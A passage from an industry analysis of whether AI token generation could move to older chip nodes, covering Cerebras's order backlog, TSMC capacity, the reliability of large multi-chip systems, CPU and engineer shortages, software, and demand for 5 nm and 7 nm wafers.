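The last row is pessimistic, since a 7 nm wafer might lose less than half its speed. But an older node makes this bottleneck worse in every case, because the operator needs more systems and more power to produce the same number of tokens.

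Cerebras is already short of data centre capacity, which it said in November 2026 was limiting its cloud revenue. Wheatley reports an order backlog of $26 billion and adjusted revenue of $231 million for the third quarter. At that rate, Cerebras would take 28 years to fill its orders. More wafers alone wouldn't help, because the company has to find buildings, power and finance before it can serve its customers.

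TSMC has the same concern for its customers. Wei told analysts in July that TSMC checks the progress of AI data centres, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips don't end up in storage.

The fab would be a fairly small part of the total investment. At $450,000 in parts per system, the systems for a 7 nm line making 25,000 wafers a month would cost over $11 billion every month, more than the line itself might cost to build.

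### Networks, CPUs, engineers and software

Splitting a model over more chips also requires more links between them, and every link can fail. Suppose each chip, with its links, fails once in ten years on average, and any failure stops the model. A copy on 1,000 Groq 3 chips would then stop every 3.7 days, and one on 2,200 of Groq's 14 nm chips every 1.7 days. A 72-GPU rack would stop every 51 days. Spare chips reduce the lost time but add to the cost. Larger networks also need more optical links, and TSMC has only just begun producing COUPE, its platform for them.

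Research agents also need ordinary CPUs to run the programs they write. TSMC makes most of these on the same leading-edge lines as GPUs, and Wei said the company is working with customers to balance the supply of the two. Moving token generation to an older node could free some leading-edge wafers for CPUs. But if the move led to many more agents, it would also raise demand for CPUs.

Engineers are scarce whatever the node. Global Semi Research says three further 3 nm phases will probably be delayed until 2028, mainly because TSMC is short of staff and is giving priority to 2 nm. A new 7 nm line would need the same people, as well as designers who could otherwise work on a newer chip.

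Software depends more on a chip's architecture than on its node. A 7 nm GPU could run most of the code written for a 5 nm one, whereas Groq and Cerebras chips need their own compilers at any node. An older node adds some work because engineers have to divide each model among more chips and keep them all busy. To stay competitive, an unfamiliar chip would also need software gains as large as those on the B200 running DeepSeek V4.

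### Would inefficient capacity find buyers?

Buyers may well accept all these disadvantages. If demand for tokens grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, as Epoch AI's rough figures suggest, the ratio of demand to supply nearly triples each year. In such a shortage, a chip that is worse than a GPU is still worth running if it produces tokens for less than somebody will pay. Even if it uses three times as much energy, a day's work still costs far less than the API price.

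Companies' behaviour supports this. Chiam and colleagues write that Anthropic added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February 2026 and would have added more with more computing power. Andrew Feldman, who runs Cerebras, told analysts that long GPU lead times create an opening for his company's hardware.

The argument is strongest for existing production lines and sites with spare power. Anyone building a new fab has to bet on demand around 2030. Wei expects demand to stay strong until then but isn't sure it won't dip along the way. He also discounts what customers tell him about their own needs because, he says, "all the truth together is not a truth". Where power is the limit, inefficient chips reduce the total supply of tokens.

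Another version of the argument is that designers should use 5 nm, which needs EUV but may be easier to get than 3 nm. TSMC has increased its 4 nm capacity in Arizona 1.8-fold this year, and Samsung has had spare capacity on its 4 nm lines. TSMC's 5 nm revenue grew by only about 3% between the first and second quarters, compared with 34% at 3 nm, which suggests less competition for 5 nm capacity.

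However, TweakTown's *TSMC's entire 3nm and 5nm production expected to be '100% booked'* relays a Taiwanese report that customers had taken all of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm capacity for 2026. If TSMC is converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm, that would also explain the slow growth in 5 nm revenue. A buyer of TSMC's 5 nm wafers is therefore competing with 3 nm customers for much of the same equipment. Samsung's 4 nm lines look like the better prospect.
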